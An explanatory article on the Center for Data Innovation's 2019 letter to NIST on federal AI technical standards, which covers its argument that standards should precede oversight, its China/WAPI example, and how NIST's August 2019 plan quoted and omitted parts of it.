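# The Center for Data Innovation's 2019 comments to NIST on federal AI standards

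## What did NIST ask for in 2019, and who was the Center for Data Innovation?

On 10 May 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, D.C., sent a short letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. NIST had asked for public comments as it prepared a plan for how federal agencies should take part in setting technical standards for artificial intelligence. The Center argued that standards have to come before oversight (rules on how people may build or use AI systems, and the supervision that enforces them). It also wanted the US government to do more to lead in standard-setting. NIST quoted the letter at length in the plan it submitted that August.

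### How the United States makes technical standards

A technical standard is a document that sets common rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product or process. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the plan that came out of the consultation, also requires a standard to be based on consensus and approved by a recognized body, conditions it takes from an international vocabulary of standards work. The American wall plug is an everyday example. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, publishes dimensions for the blades and slots, and companies build to them, so a lamp from one maker fits an outlet from another.

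Most US standards come from a standards developing organization (SDO), such as ASTM International or the engineers' association IEEE, which typically brings together companies, researchers, users and officials to agree on a text under an open procedure. The result is a voluntary consensus standard, which binds no one unless a law or contract adopts it. Federal agencies take part but do not run the process. According to NIST, they tell the drafters what they need, lend technical experts, write finished standards into policies and regulations, and cite them in purchasing. Once a standard is part of a regulation or purchasing requirement, a company that ignores it may break a rule or lose a government contract.

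NIST's work on emergency-response robots is an example of a federal agency's role in developing standards. NIST did much of the technical work, developing test methods and performance measures for ground and aerial robots so that buyers could compare models on the same tasks. A committee of ASTM International, a private body, then took up the test methods to reach agreement on them and publish them as standards.

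This division of labor has a legal basis in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which put the preference for voluntary consensus standards into statute. Circular A-119, issued by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises federal agencies, sets out how agencies should follow it. The circular's stated reasons are to save the government the cost of developing its own standards, to support growth and trade, and to draw on private expertise. Agencies should use such standards "whenever practicable and appropriate," which leaves them some discretion.

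Other governments direct the process more centrally. NIST wrote, without naming a country, that some of them use standards to support domestic industry, sometimes at the expense of open competition. The agency also warned that a standard written too early may not reflect the technology or may rest on too little understanding of it. If a standard comes too late, the market may never adopt it because established products already have so much infrastructure behind them.

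### The executive order and the request for information

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on maintaining American leadership in AI, on 11 February 2019. Section 6(d) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 180 days (until 10 August 2019) to issue a plan for federal engagement in developing technical standards and related tools for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems.

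The order required NIST to set out the federal government's priority needs for standardization in AI development and deployment, and to identify the standards bodies that agencies should join to establish or support US technical leadership in them. The plan also had to describe the opportunities for American leadership and the obstacles to it. It had to be consistent with Circular A-119, and NIST had to consult companies, academics and non-governmental groups. Section 6(d) required NIST to plan how agencies would engage with standards work, but not to write the standards or propose rules for AI companies.

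NIST issued a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which an agency asks for comments before it writes a policy. The Federal Register (2019), the government's daily journal of official notices, published it on 1 May. NIST defined AI broadly, as software or hardware that can learn to solve complex problems, make predictions or perform tasks that need human-like perception, planning or communication. Its examples ranged from voicemail transcription to automated vehicles. Commenters could define "standards" however they liked, as long as they explained what they meant. They could also write about tools that support standards, such as test code, reference datasets and documented use cases.

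The RFI listed 18 topics in three groups:

- Topics 1 to 8 dealt with the state of the field: which AI standards and tools existed, which ones SDOs were developing, whether the work was keeping up with need, and whether industries would want standards of their own or general ones. Topic 8 asked what standards would help establish the "trustworthy aspects" of AI, with accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness as examples.
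- Topics 9 to 12 dealt with American leadership: how urgent the need was, where the United States led or lagged, and how it could gain or keep a lead.
- Topics 13 to 18 dealt with the government's own part, including the needs of individual agencies, how to choose between general and sector-specific work, and what would get finished standards into practice.

Topic 16 matters most for the Center's letter. In it, NIST said the government's current approach to standards "emphasizes private sector leadership" and asked whether it was adequate. NIST also asked what role the federal government should play in getting AI standards written on time, for private and government use.

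Elsewhere in the same notice, NIST wrote that a voluntary process led by the private sector produces the "vast majority" of standards, and the executive order tied the plan to Circular A-119. A commenter was therefore unlikely to persuade NIST to hand standard-writing to the government, but how much more agencies should do within the existing system was still an open question.

None of the 18 topics covered whether or when the government should regulate AI, but NIST said commenters could raise anything that would inform the plan. The Center chose to discuss the order in which standards and oversight should come.

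NIST first set the deadline at 31 May, then extended it to 10 June because several interested parties said they could not finish in time. The RFI drew 97 comments. NIST also held a workshop at the end of May and later took comments on a draft of the plan.

The Center is the first organization by date in NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards*. Its letter arrived nine days after the notice appeared, and the only three older entries are under the names of individuals. About forty entries are dated the final day, including those from Google, Amazon, Intel, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Comments also came from standards bodies such as ASTM International, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, a privacy advocacy group), the American Medical Association, and, in a joint submission, the Center for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute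 and other research groups.

### The Center, ITIF and their funders

The Center for Data Innovation studies data, technology and public policy as an advocate, with the stated aim of promoting policies that maximize the benefits of "data-driven innovation." In 2018 it described itself as affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank for science and technology policy. *About the Center* now describes it as "a part of" ITIF. ITIF was founded in 2006 and is a nonprofit that describes itself as nonpartisan.

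Daniel Castro and Joshua New signed the letter. Castro was the Center's director and a vice president of ITIF. New was a senior policy analyst at the Center and had written most directly on what the government should do about AI. Castro's response to the ACLU that August gives some idea of his outlook. The ACLU had run photographs of California legislators against a database of mugshots, and in ITIF's *ACLU Claims About Facial Recognition Are Misleading* (2019), he replied that independent federal testing had consistently found facial recognition highly accurate.

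The Center says only that its money comes from corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* names those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The 2026 version includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, alongside drug makers, telecommunications companies and a few family and charitable foundations. It gives no amounts, and it doesn't show who supported ITIF in 2019, when the Center wrote its letter. Anthropic, for example, did not exist until 2021.

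Evidence from closer to the time supports this. In 2021, when ITIF and 12 other organizations wrote to Congress against two antitrust bills, Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* reported that Amazon, Facebook and Google were among ITIF's listed supporters. The article is openly hostile to the signatories, but it takes ITIF's supporters from ITIF's own disclosure. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2020) records that ITIF also received a two-year grant of $100,000 for general operating support, awarded in November 2020.

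Large technology companies seem to have helped fund ITIF around the time of the letter. Several companies on these lists, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sent NIST their own comments, so they had a stake in the outcome. None of this shows that a donor shaped what Castro and New wrote, and the letter's views closely match what the Center had been publishing for at least a year.

### The Center's position before the letter

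The fullest statement of those views is *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (New, 2018), a December 2018 report that made 40 recommendations to Congress and the administration. New sorted government approaches to AI into abdication, regulation and facilitation, and complained that the United States had mostly chosen abdication. He argued that leaving AI to the market ignores market failures. Companies underinvest in research and training because rivals capture part of the benefit, and potential users wait until somebody else has proved the technology. He wanted mostly facilitation, with some of the other two. The Center therefore wanted the government to support AI with more public money, data and purchasing, though it was wary of one kind of government action.

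Recommendations 34 to 36 cover that kind. In number 34, New asked regulators to adopt a principle he called algorithmic accountability. It puts the burden on the operator who deploys an algorithm rather than on the developer who wrote it. The operator should have controls to verify that the system acts as intended and be able to identify and correct harmful outcomes.

New described how a regulator would apply this when an operator's algorithm has broken an existing law and done significant harm. The regulator first examines whether the operator had adequate ways of checking that the system was working as intended, such as explanations of its decisions or measures of its confidence. The regulator then examines whether the operator could find and fix harm, for example through impact assessments, error analysis or tests for bias. Penalties are lighter for operators who took more care. The goal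 is to minimize risk rather than eliminate error, and New compared it with vehicle safety standards, which do not require a car to be perfectly safe.

In number 35 he urged Congress to reject "blanket mandates" for algorithms, such as a general duty to disclose how they work, and any new regulator devoted only to algorithms. His main argument was that it is unreasonable to hold software to a stricter rule than human decisions. Taxi drivers do not have to report why they passed a passenger by, and employers do not have to publish a review of every résumé, although both kinds of decision are open to bias. He added that compulsory disclosure would let competitors, especially Chinese companies, copy valuable code. In number 36 he asked for more technical expertise among regulators and policymakers, including the means to hire staff who can scrutinize algorithms.

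The consistency argument is weaker where the people harmed cannot take their business elsewhere, as New conceded. A bank loses money when its software misjudges borrowers, but a court system faces few consequences when biased software keeps someone in prison. He accepted narrow mandates for such cases, including impact assessments for public agencies and open-source code for algorithms that influence judges.

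A harder problem is that New's scheme depends on regulators judging whether an operator's controls were good enough. He left that test "open to interpretation" and expected it to change over time. An agreed standard for measuring bias or explainability would give regulators and operators a clearer basis for that judgment, but the report does not make that connection.

It also doesn't say who should lead in setting AI standards generally, and discusses the subject only for the military. New observed that no commercial or government body was responsible for testing and validating AI performance or safety standards, which made it hard for the Defense Department to tell whether a commercial product was fit for its purposes. In Recommendation 21, he proposed a joint government-industry body that could, among other things, publish performance and safety standards for key military uses. He suggested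 other jobs for NIST, such as helping to build a representative dataset of faces for developers of facial recognition.

The Center had briefly addressed the government's role in AI standards in October 2018, in comments to the office that coordinates federal research on information technology, which was updating a national plan for AI research. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI RFI Responses* (2018), signed by Castro, said that the government could speed up the development of reliable benchmarks for AI systems. It also said that the government had "an important role" in ensuring that the private sector continued to develop voluntary, consensus-based standards, both at home and internationally. Circular A-119 sets out the same arrangement, in which the private sector writes standards and the government encourages that work. The comments did not specify whether the government should do so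 by putting staff on committees, funding research or setting conditions on what agencies buy.

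## What did the letter argue?

Castro and New made two arguments in the Center for Data Innovation's letter (2019). Most of the letter is about the order in which standards and oversight should come. A shorter part is about US leadership in standard-setting, where their main concern was China. New's announcement on the Center's website reproduced only the letter's opening paragraph, which is mostly about standards and oversight and does not mention China.

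### Standards before oversight

Castro and New began with a complaint about vocabulary. People used "AI standards" to mean technical standards, but they also used it to mean the oversight of AI systems. The Center gave technical standards a wide scope, from safety, accuracy and security to ethics, and cited an IEEE project that was drafting standards for transparency and privacy. The argument then runs as follows:

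1. Effective oversight depends on technical standards, because regulators need agreed definitions and measures to judge a system by.
2. Policymakers nevertheless give oversight "a disproportionately large share of attention," and many are eager to write rules in response to public worries such as algorithmic bias.
3. If they rush, without the necessary scientific and technical understanding, the rules will be "arbitrary and ineffective."
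4. NIST should therefore put technical standards first, so that any later oversight can reduce risk without holding back useful applications.

Other responses to the RFI support the complaint about vocabulary. EPIC (2019), the privacy group, urged NIST to implement the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and called them "the first international standard for AI." One of those principles is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, which would need much more definition before anyone could test a product against it. The Center for Human Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley, listed among the "standards" it wanted a requirement that companies publish the possible harmful side effects of their systems, which is oversight in the Center for Data Innovation's terms.

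Castro and New cited no source for their claim that policymakers were paying more attention to oversight than to technical work, and they named no bill, agency or official as an example. The Center for Human Compatible AI thought the United States was doing too little on oversight. It said the country lagged behind Europe on transparency and accountability, and pointed to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

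The third step depends on what counts as enough understanding. Castro and New first wrote that standards are "often" a prerequisite for oversight, but later that effective oversight "will hinge on" standards that are robust and widely adopted. A regulator can also learn a lot about a technology from research, its own tests or company records years before a committee agrees on a standard. Requiring regulators to wait for widely adopted standards is therefore a much stronger demand than requiring them to understand what they regulate, which few people would oppose. The letter doesn't give a separate argument for the stronger demand.

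Judging by the schedules at the time, a policymaker who accepted the Center's proposed sequence in 2019 would probably have waited two or three years for the basic standards, and longer for companies to adopt them. In a joint response, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) listed the standards then in progress. The main international committee on AI, known as SC 42, expected to publish its basic concepts and terminology in March 2021 and a framework for machine learning systems in March 2022. IEEE's project on algorithmic bias was due to run until December 2021.

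### The transparency example

In the letter's most developed example, Castro and New noted that the law may require some decisions, such as those of judges, to be transparent. They argued that without a standard for defining and measuring algorithmic transparency, nobody can objectively tell whether a system meets that requirement or which of two systems meets it better.

Suppose a court wants software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One vendor publishes its source code, which few defendants can read. Another lists the factors that went into the score. A third gives a plain-language reason for each score, though that reason may not reflect how the software calculated it. All three can claim to be transparent, and the court has no agreed way to check or rank those claims.

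The joint response from the Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers outlined a standard that would help. It proposed a scale of explainability levels, which could take account of:

- who can understand the explanation (the user, any trained researcher, or only the original developer)
- how much of the system's behavior it accounts for
- how hard it is to obtain
- whether it describes what the algorithm did or rationalizes the result afterward.

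With such a scale, a court could set a minimum level and vendors could test their products against it. Someone would still have to choose the level based on what a defendant is owed. Legislators or judges could settle that question before the engineers finish the scale.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a civil liberties group, agreed with much of the Center for Data Innovation's reasoning. It wrote that agencies would need a systematic way to assess AI systems against requirements such as transparency mandates, and that a standard process would make agencies more consistent and give companies more certainty. But it gave a different reason to care about explanations, which is that people can dispute a decision only if they know what information and reasoning went into it. Castro and New mentioned only that the lack of a standard discourages adoption of the technology.

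The Center for Democracy & Technology also pointed out that existing law covered many of these decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, had made clear that saying the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders were already turning to AI for such decisions. Discover, for example, planned to start using machine learning from ZestFinance in the second half of 2019 to help decide on personal loans.

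Lending rules pose a difficulty for the Center's argument. The standards for AI transparency were still in draft, yet lenders had a fairly definite legal duty to explain their decisions, because the rule specifies what they must tell applicants. A technical standard could still help show whether the reasons a lender gives are the ones its model actually used. The transparency example is therefore a stronger argument against vague duties than against rules that specify the required result.

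Outsiders can sometimes find a problem without a standard. The Center for Democracy & Technology cited a 2018 test in which the ACLU used Amazon's facial recognition tool to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and got 28 false matches. But when Castro and the ACLU disagreed in 2019 over the ACLU's California test, they relied on different evidence. An agreed procedure for testing these systems as police would use them might have narrowed their disagreement.

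The Center for Human Compatible AI wanted some rules to come first. It argued that companies know the most about what their products do but have little incentive to publish unfavorable findings. As long as nobody expects them to, standards will be "reactive rather than proactive." It wanted companies to disclose side effects, much as drug makers have to establish safety and builders have to file environmental impact reports. It also wanted software with enough American users to undergo outside studies of its effects on them, such as addiction or loss of attention. Rules like these would produce some of the technical understanding that Castro and New thought regulators should have before writing any rules. The letter does not consider this possibility.

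### Premature rules and premature standards

Castro and New feared that governments would write rules before there were standards, while two business groups warned NIST that standards could arrive before the technology was ready for them. ITI (2019) wrote that a technology has to develop before anyone starts to standardize it. ITI is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of more than 65 technology companies, and is separate from ITIF. Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives, likewise warned against "premature standards setting for still nascent applications."

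These concerns imply different advice about what NIST should do now, since the Center wanted the agency to press ahead with standards. A government could also act on both concerns by letting the technology mature, waiting for standards, and only then considering oversight. None of the three groups proposed that sequence, but it follows from combining their warnings.

Both business groups wanted NIST to act. ITI said industry needed standards for foundational concepts and management practices. It also asked governments to keep the broad concepts in legislation separate from voluntary technical standards, much as Castro and New had. Business Roundtable wanted NIST to define the key characteristics of trustworthy AI with help from agencies, companies and researchers. So there was a fair amount of agreement that definitions should come early.

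The groups agreed less on whether the same standards could serve everyone. The Center called for "common" but flexible standards. Business Roundtable argued, in effect, that trustworthiness and fairness look different from one industry to another, and the Center for Democracy & Technology doubted that the same technical criteria could fit every AI system. If they were right, standards would be ready, and oversight could begin, at different times for different uses. Standards for lending might be ready years before those for medical diagnosis, or the other way around.

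### China and the WAPI case

In their second argument, Castro and New asked the US government to "play a more active leadership role" in AI standards, to get good standards widely adopted and to stop other countries from manipulating them. They wrote that China had a history of using its own national standards as trade barriers and had more recently been building influence in international standards bodies. They warned that China "may intend" to shape AI standards in those bodies in ways that hurt foreign firms. Their example was WAPI, a Chinese encryption standard for wireless networks.

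The global standard for wireless local networks was Wi-Fi, which IEEE had developed and anyone could download for free. A Chinese standards group designed WAPI to fix what it saw as weaknesses in Wi-Fi's encryption. In late 2003, China announced that all wireless networking equipment sold there would have to comply with WAPI from 1 June 2004, according to Cromer's 2005 law review article, *China's WAPI Policy*. Foreign manufacturers could get access to WAPI only by licensing it from one of about two dozen Chinese firms that the government had picked. These firms were potential competitors, and the manufacturers worried that they would have to hand over their own technology in return.

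China backed down before the deadline. Intel had said in March 2004 that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to the country, and three US cabinet members had written to the Chinese government to object. Vice President Dick Cheney raised the matter with Chinese officials in April, according to conference slides from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2004). On 21 April Vice Premier Wu Yi announced an indefinite delay. China also promised a policy of "technology neutrality" on wireless internet standards, the US Trade Representative said in InternetNews' *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline*.

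China then took WAPI to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). InformationWeek reported that in March 2006 only 22 percent of ISO's members supported it, while 86 percent backed IEEE's improved security standard for Wi-Fi. Some members objected that China had developed WAPI largely in private and had not disclosed some of the algorithms. China tried again in October 2009, proposing WAPI as what IEEE 802, the IEEE committee responsible for Wi-Fi, called an "alternative security mechanism." It withdrew that proposal in late 2011, and Myles (2012) noted the project's cancellation in *Minutes of IEEE 802 JTC1 Standing Committee teleconference on 9 February 2012*.

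The requirement returned in China in another form. The United States complained in the World Trade Organization's *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009) that a Chinese ministry would approve mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Officials had told the Americans that no written measure required this. The ministry had previously approved no phones that connected to the internet over wireless local networks, so foreign manufacturers had to disable the feature before they could sell there. The new policy let Wi-Fi phones into the market for the first time.

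The WAPI case is good evidence that China used a national standard to favor its own companies. Castro and New feared that China would also use international standards bodies to its advantage in AI, but the case is much weaker evidence for that, because WAPI failed twice at the international level. They describe the 2003 mandate but not its suspension or the ISO vote. Trade diplomacy and pressure from companies such as Intel seem to have stopped the mandate, and American seats on standards committees had little to do with it. Participation mattered more in 2006, when IEEE's engineers published detailed arguments against WAPI during the ISO vote, but IEEE is a private body, not part of the US government.

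ITI was far less worried about international bodies. It told NIST that they all follow a World Trade Organization (WTO) code of practice that prevents any one country from gaining a strategic advantage, and it rejected talk of "winning the AI standards race." The ISO votes on WAPI are consistent with that view. WTO rules did less to restrain China at home. Cromer argued that the original mandate violated China's duty to base its technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, and five years later the ministry was still insisting on WAPI in phones. The Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers suggested that the United States consider bringing WTO cases against such violations. That remedy fits the WAPI case better than a larger presence on committees does.

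WAPI is also an imperfect comparison for AI standards, because it governed how devices connect, and ITI noted that little work had yet been done on AI standards of that kind. A standard for measuring bias doesn't keep anyone out of a market by itself. It becomes a barrier when a government requires products to comply before they can be sold, as China did with WAPI.

Like the Center, other groups wanted the United States to be more active in AI standards. Business Roundtable asked for full and coordinated participation by government, companies and researchers. The Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers thought American companies were doing little on AI standards, given that they led the field. The United States already had a role, since ANSI ran the secretariat of SC 42, but the letter doesn't mention this.

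### What the letter left out

Castro and New asked for more government activity, but did not say which standards bodies agencies should join or what the government should spend. They did not ask for industry-led standards, despite ITIF's corporate supporters. The words "voluntary" and "consensus" do not appear in the letter, although Castro had used both in his comments on federal AI research seven months earlier. He and New also never said whether the government's reliance on private-sector leadership was adequate, which was the question in topic 16.

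Other commenters took clearer positions. ITI said industry was best placed to decide which standards to develop and where, and cautioned the government against designating particular bodies to develop them. The Center for Democracy & Technology preferred open processes run by NIST, which it thought could include a wider range of interests, and wanted anyone to be able to read the resulting standards. The Center for Human Compatible AI advised the government to consult academics separately, because profit motivates private companies.

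The Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers answered topic 16 directly. They judged existing policy adequate but expected the market to produce too few safety standards, because companies invest mostly in standards that help them sell things. Like Castro and New, they wanted more government involvement, but their reason was this domestic market failure, which would apply even if China had no interest in AI standards.

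In the letter, Castro and New called oversight "important" and wrote about making future oversight effective. They did not repeat the 2018 report's opposition to blanket mandates and to a new regulator for algorithms, or its proposals for penalties. But they also did not say how good or how widely used standards would have to be before oversight could begin, or what regulators should do about harm in the meantime. People who wanted better regulation and people who hoped to delay it indefinitely could therefore both have signed the letter.

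The Center for Data Innovation also treated standards as neutral groundwork, the "scientific underpinning" for later decisions. The Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers were more wary, warning that compliance with a standard could become a de facto shield against liability and that the cost of compliance could keep smaller companies out. If that happens, the committee that drafts a standard will have made some of the choices about oversight before any legislature considers them.

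## What did NIST's plan take from the letter, and what did it leave out?

After sending the letter, the Center presented the opening panel at NIST's public workshop on 30 May 2019. NIST quoted about 200 words of the letter in both the draft plan and the final plan. The quoted passage explains what technical standards are good for. NIST did not include the letter's argument that standards should come before oversight anywhere in the plan.

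### The May workshop

About 215 people attended the workshop at NIST's campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and another 210 followed it online. New moderated the Center's panel. The speakers were Jason Matusow, who ran Microsoft's corporate standards group; Anthony Robbins, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia; and Lynne Parker, assistant director for AI at the White House science office.

In *What's Next in Standards Setting for AI?*, New (2019) announced the panel as a partnership with NIST. He told people who had already registered to register again on NIST's website because the time and place had changed, so the Center may have planned the event before it became part of the workshop. One of his questions for the panel was what role standard-setting has "in creating the underlying scientific understanding for regulating AI," which is the letter's main argument put as a question.

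The announcement used terms more loosely than the letter. New cited companies' internal review processes and outside advisory boards as evidence that industry was establishing "robust technical and professional standards," but neither is a technical standard in NIST's sense. Three weeks earlier, he and Castro had complained that people used "AI standards" to mean different things.

The best account of the discussion comes from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a standards development organization for data and information. NIST asked the panel whether it helped to divide AI into six stages, from data collection, through the model and its testing, to deployment, monitoring and the final decision or prediction. All the speakers wanted a balance between standards and innovation, which NISO thought reflected a political climate of "low-to-no regulation." NISO reported no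 dispute on the panel about when oversight should begin.

The smaller group sessions that followed were livelier. Participants agreed most on ethics. They wanted government agencies to develop ethical standards and tie them to technical ones, so that technical details would not undermine the ethical aims. They argued more about whether to count things like data formats, measures of bias in a system's results, and licenses for the people or algorithms that judge fairness as standards. That disagreement supports the letter's complaint about vocabulary. But the participants wanted ethical and technical standards to develop together, while Castro and New wanted policymakers to concentrate on technical standards first.

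### The text box

NIST released the draft plan on 2 July and submitted the final plan on 9 August. Both have a text box titled "One Perspective on AI Technical Standards," on pages 6 and 7 of the draft and page 10 of the final version. Apart from a one-line introduction, the box is quoted entirely from the letter, and the quotation is the same in both versions. NIST took the text of a box from only one other response to the RFI, which came from IEEE.

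The quotation begins with the Center's list of what standards can cover, from safety and accuracy to "even ethics." It then gives the letter's two reasons for having them. Standards help developers build systems that are safe and secure and that work with other technology, and they let people evaluate and compare systems. The quotation then gives the example of transparency in judicial decisions and ends with the point that standards will often help determine whether a system is appropriate for a particular use.

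An ellipsis marks where NIST removed a sentence about IEEE's work on ethics from the passage it quoted. The more important omissions are unmarked because they fall outside the quotation. NIST left out the Center for Data Innovation's complaint, just before the quoted passage, that policymakers give oversight too much attention, and its warning about rushed rules soon after. NIST also left out the section on China.

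The omissions change the purpose of the transparency example. Castro and New used it to show that regulators cannot judge a system without an agreed measure. In the box, it mainly shows that standards help people choose between systems and that their absence discourages adoption. Someone who read only the plan would not learn that the Center had a view on when governments should regulate AI.

NIST did not explain its selection, but the plan's scope probably accounts for it. The box is in a section on which AI standards the country needs, and the executive order had not asked NIST to say when agencies should regulate. NIST also describes itself as "a nonregulatory agency" in its press release on the final plan, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development* (2019). A passage on the uses of standards therefore suited the plan better than a warning to policymakers.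 NIST avoided endorsing the passage it printed by calling the box "One Perspective."

### The final plan beside the letter

NIST's plan matches the letter most closely on the government's role. The letter called for "a more active leadership role" in AI standards. The plan's executive summary says that US leadership in AI depends on the federal government playing an "active and purpose-driven role" in developing those standards, though the main text says only that leadership "will benefit from" such a role. NIST also kept the traditional reliance on the private sector, which the letter does not discuss. The plan called federal engagement "necessary—but not sufficient" and said that companies and academics had to lead as well.

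NIST was more specific than the letter about what agencies should do, and gave them four levels of engagement to choose from:

- **Monitoring:** following a standards project or the wider work of an SDO.
- **Participating:** commenting on important standards and contributing to them, possibly as a committee observer.
- **Influencing:** working directly with industry and international participants, and providing expertise.
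- **Leading:** convening a group, editing a standard or serving on an SDO's board.

Each agency was to choose its level of engagement for each project according to its needs. The executive order had told NIST to identify standards organizations that agencies should join, but NIST deliberately named none as a priority and listed the AI work of ISO, IEEE, ASTM and others in an appendix.

The plan's four recommendations for the federal government were to:

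1. Improve coordination and expertise. An interagency subcommittee on AI would appoint a Standards Coordinator, and agencies would train staff and offer them a career path that rewards standards work.
2. Fund research on how to put trustworthiness into standards, including metrics and datasets for testing whether systems are reliable and robust.
3. Expand partnerships with the private sector, and join standards projects early, when participants settle their scope and leadership.
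4. Promote US priorities abroad, work with "like-minded countries," and track foreign governments' strategies for AI standards.

The Center would have had little reason to object to any of these. The fourth is close to its request for a strong American presence in international standards bodies, and the second would produce some of the technical understanding it wanted regulators to have. But none of them addresses the letter's main request, that NIST "rebalance the conversation" to put technical standards ahead of oversight.

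NIST was also more guarded than the letter about foreign competition. In its passage on governments that manage standards centrally, it asked only for "special attention" to keep them from impeding American interests, and did not mention China or WAPI. It did advise agencies to prioritize work on standards that would not become trade barriers, the danger the WAPI case illustrates.

NIST warned of premature standards but did not repeat Castro and New's warning about premature regulation. It doubted whether there was enough scientific basis yet for standards on social and ethical questions, which the Center had included in the scope of technical standards.

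NIST treated regulation as part of agencies' ordinary work. It listed "regulatory policies where needed" alongside research, standards development and purchasing, and did not say that one had to come before another. NIST praised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as "ahead of the curve," partly for proposing a regulatory framework for medical software that continues to change as it learns from use. Yet according to the plan's appendix, IEEE was still working on terminology for evaluating the safety of AI medical devices. On a strict reading of the letter, the FDA was moving too soon, but NIST saw it as an agency that understood how AI would affect its mission.

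The plan does support the Center's view that much of the technical groundwork was missing. NIST sorted AI standards into nine areas, such as terminology, data, safety and risk management. Eight had at least some approved standards, but those for the ninth, trustworthiness, were only "being developed." NIST added that work on safety, risk management and explainability was at an early stage and needed more research.

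NIST did propose its own sequence in the final plan, writing that "standards flow from principles" and that a first step would be broad agreement on a core set of AI principles. The NIST draft had mentioned principles but had not put them first. This sequence is compatible with the letter, since oversight could still come after standards. But it requires people to agree on some questions of value before engineers can settle what to measure, a step the letter does not include.

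### Edits from other commenters

The similarities between the letter and the plan are weak evidence that the letter influenced the plan. The executive order already called for American leadership in standards, and Circular A-119 already favored the private sector. Other groups made the same points. ITI, the technology trade association, told NIST in June that the government should be "an active participant" in standards work led by industry. ACT | The App Association (2019), which represents small software developers, supported private-sector leadership in its response to the RFI and later found "many of our proposals" in the draft, as the Center could have too.

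There is also no version of the plan from before the RFI, so nobody can compare the plan with a draft written without the letter. The quotation in the box is the only part of the plan that clearly came from the Center.

Comments on the draft are easier to trace, because both versions are public. Some of the wording that commenters proposed appears in the final plan with little or no change:

- The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) asked NIST to add that standards should help AI systems function "in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles." NIST adopted the whole sentence word for word.
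- Microsoft (2019) thought the draft seemed to equate standards with those of ISO and its partner body, the IEC. NIST added Microsoft's point that many types of organizations develop standards, with "a broad spectrum of formality, structure and approach."
- The U.S. Chamber Technology Engagement Center (2019), part of the country's largest business lobby, asked NIST to distinguish technical from non-technical standards. NIST used its wording, including the point that technical standards cannot address every social and ethical issue.
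- Ponikvar (2019), commenting from an office of the Department of Homeland Security, noticed a missing step in the instructions for agencies. NIST inserted it exactly as proposed: "Identify the appropriate level of engagement."

In another of its edits, Microsoft argued that engineers who write technical standards should not have to resolve legal and ethical questions. NIST accordingly added that "specialists trained in law and ethics" should consider those questions. The final plan quotes the Center's view that technical standards can cover "even ethics" and, six pages later, gives Microsoft's reason for caution about standards that address ethics.

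Microsoft also made a distinction similar to Castro and New's between standards and oversight. It told NIST that standards are useful for implementing laws and policies but "are distinct from the act of creating" them, and asked NIST to make this clearer in the plan. NIST kept regulation in its list of agency activities and changed "policies" to "supportive policies," which doesn't seem to address the request.

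NIST compromised on who should decide which risks are acceptable. The draft said that this was ultimately up to "system owners." The Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers wanted the sentence struck because it ignored the effects on everyone else. They pointed out that a maker of self-driving cars already has to follow regulations and standards. NIST kept the sentence but changed it to "system owners and users" and added that they decide "within existing regulations and policies." The revision acknowledges the law but still gives no say to people who neither own nor use a system, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car.

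Commenters sometimes disagreed with each other. NIST wrote in its draft that the place of ethics in standards should depend closely on the degree of risk to humans. The Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signers objected that this might confine ethics to high-risk systems, when it belonged in all AI standards work from the start. SIIA (2019), a trade association for software and digital information companies, endorsed the sentence. NIST kept the link to risk and expanded it to cover the type, likelihood and consequences of a risk as well as its degree.

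NIST did not adopt everything industry proposed either. ITI's *Response to Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019) proposed a coordination board with members from all the relevant agencies, but NIST kept only the single coordinator. NIST did accept ITI's suggestion that agencies help modify existing standards that do not fully meet their needs, as well as help develop new ones.

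The Center is not among the 43 entries in NIST's *Public Comments* (2019), which lists those who commented on the draft. The draft already showed which parts of the letter NIST had chosen, but the Center seems not to have responded by asking NIST to restore the warning about oversight.

### How EPIC and Wiley Rein read the plan

EPIC and the law firm Wiley Rein both summarized the four recommendations, but they drew attention to different parts of the plan. EPIC's *NIST Publishes Plan For AI Technical Standards* (2019) emphasized ethics, privacy and "human-centered" values. EPIC quoted NIST's statement that people who develop AI standards should act consistently with government policies on these matters, but not the next sentence, where NIST said it was unclear how to put such concerns into standards. EPIC also mentioned its support for the OECD's AI principles, which NIST cited in the plan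 as one of several such efforts.

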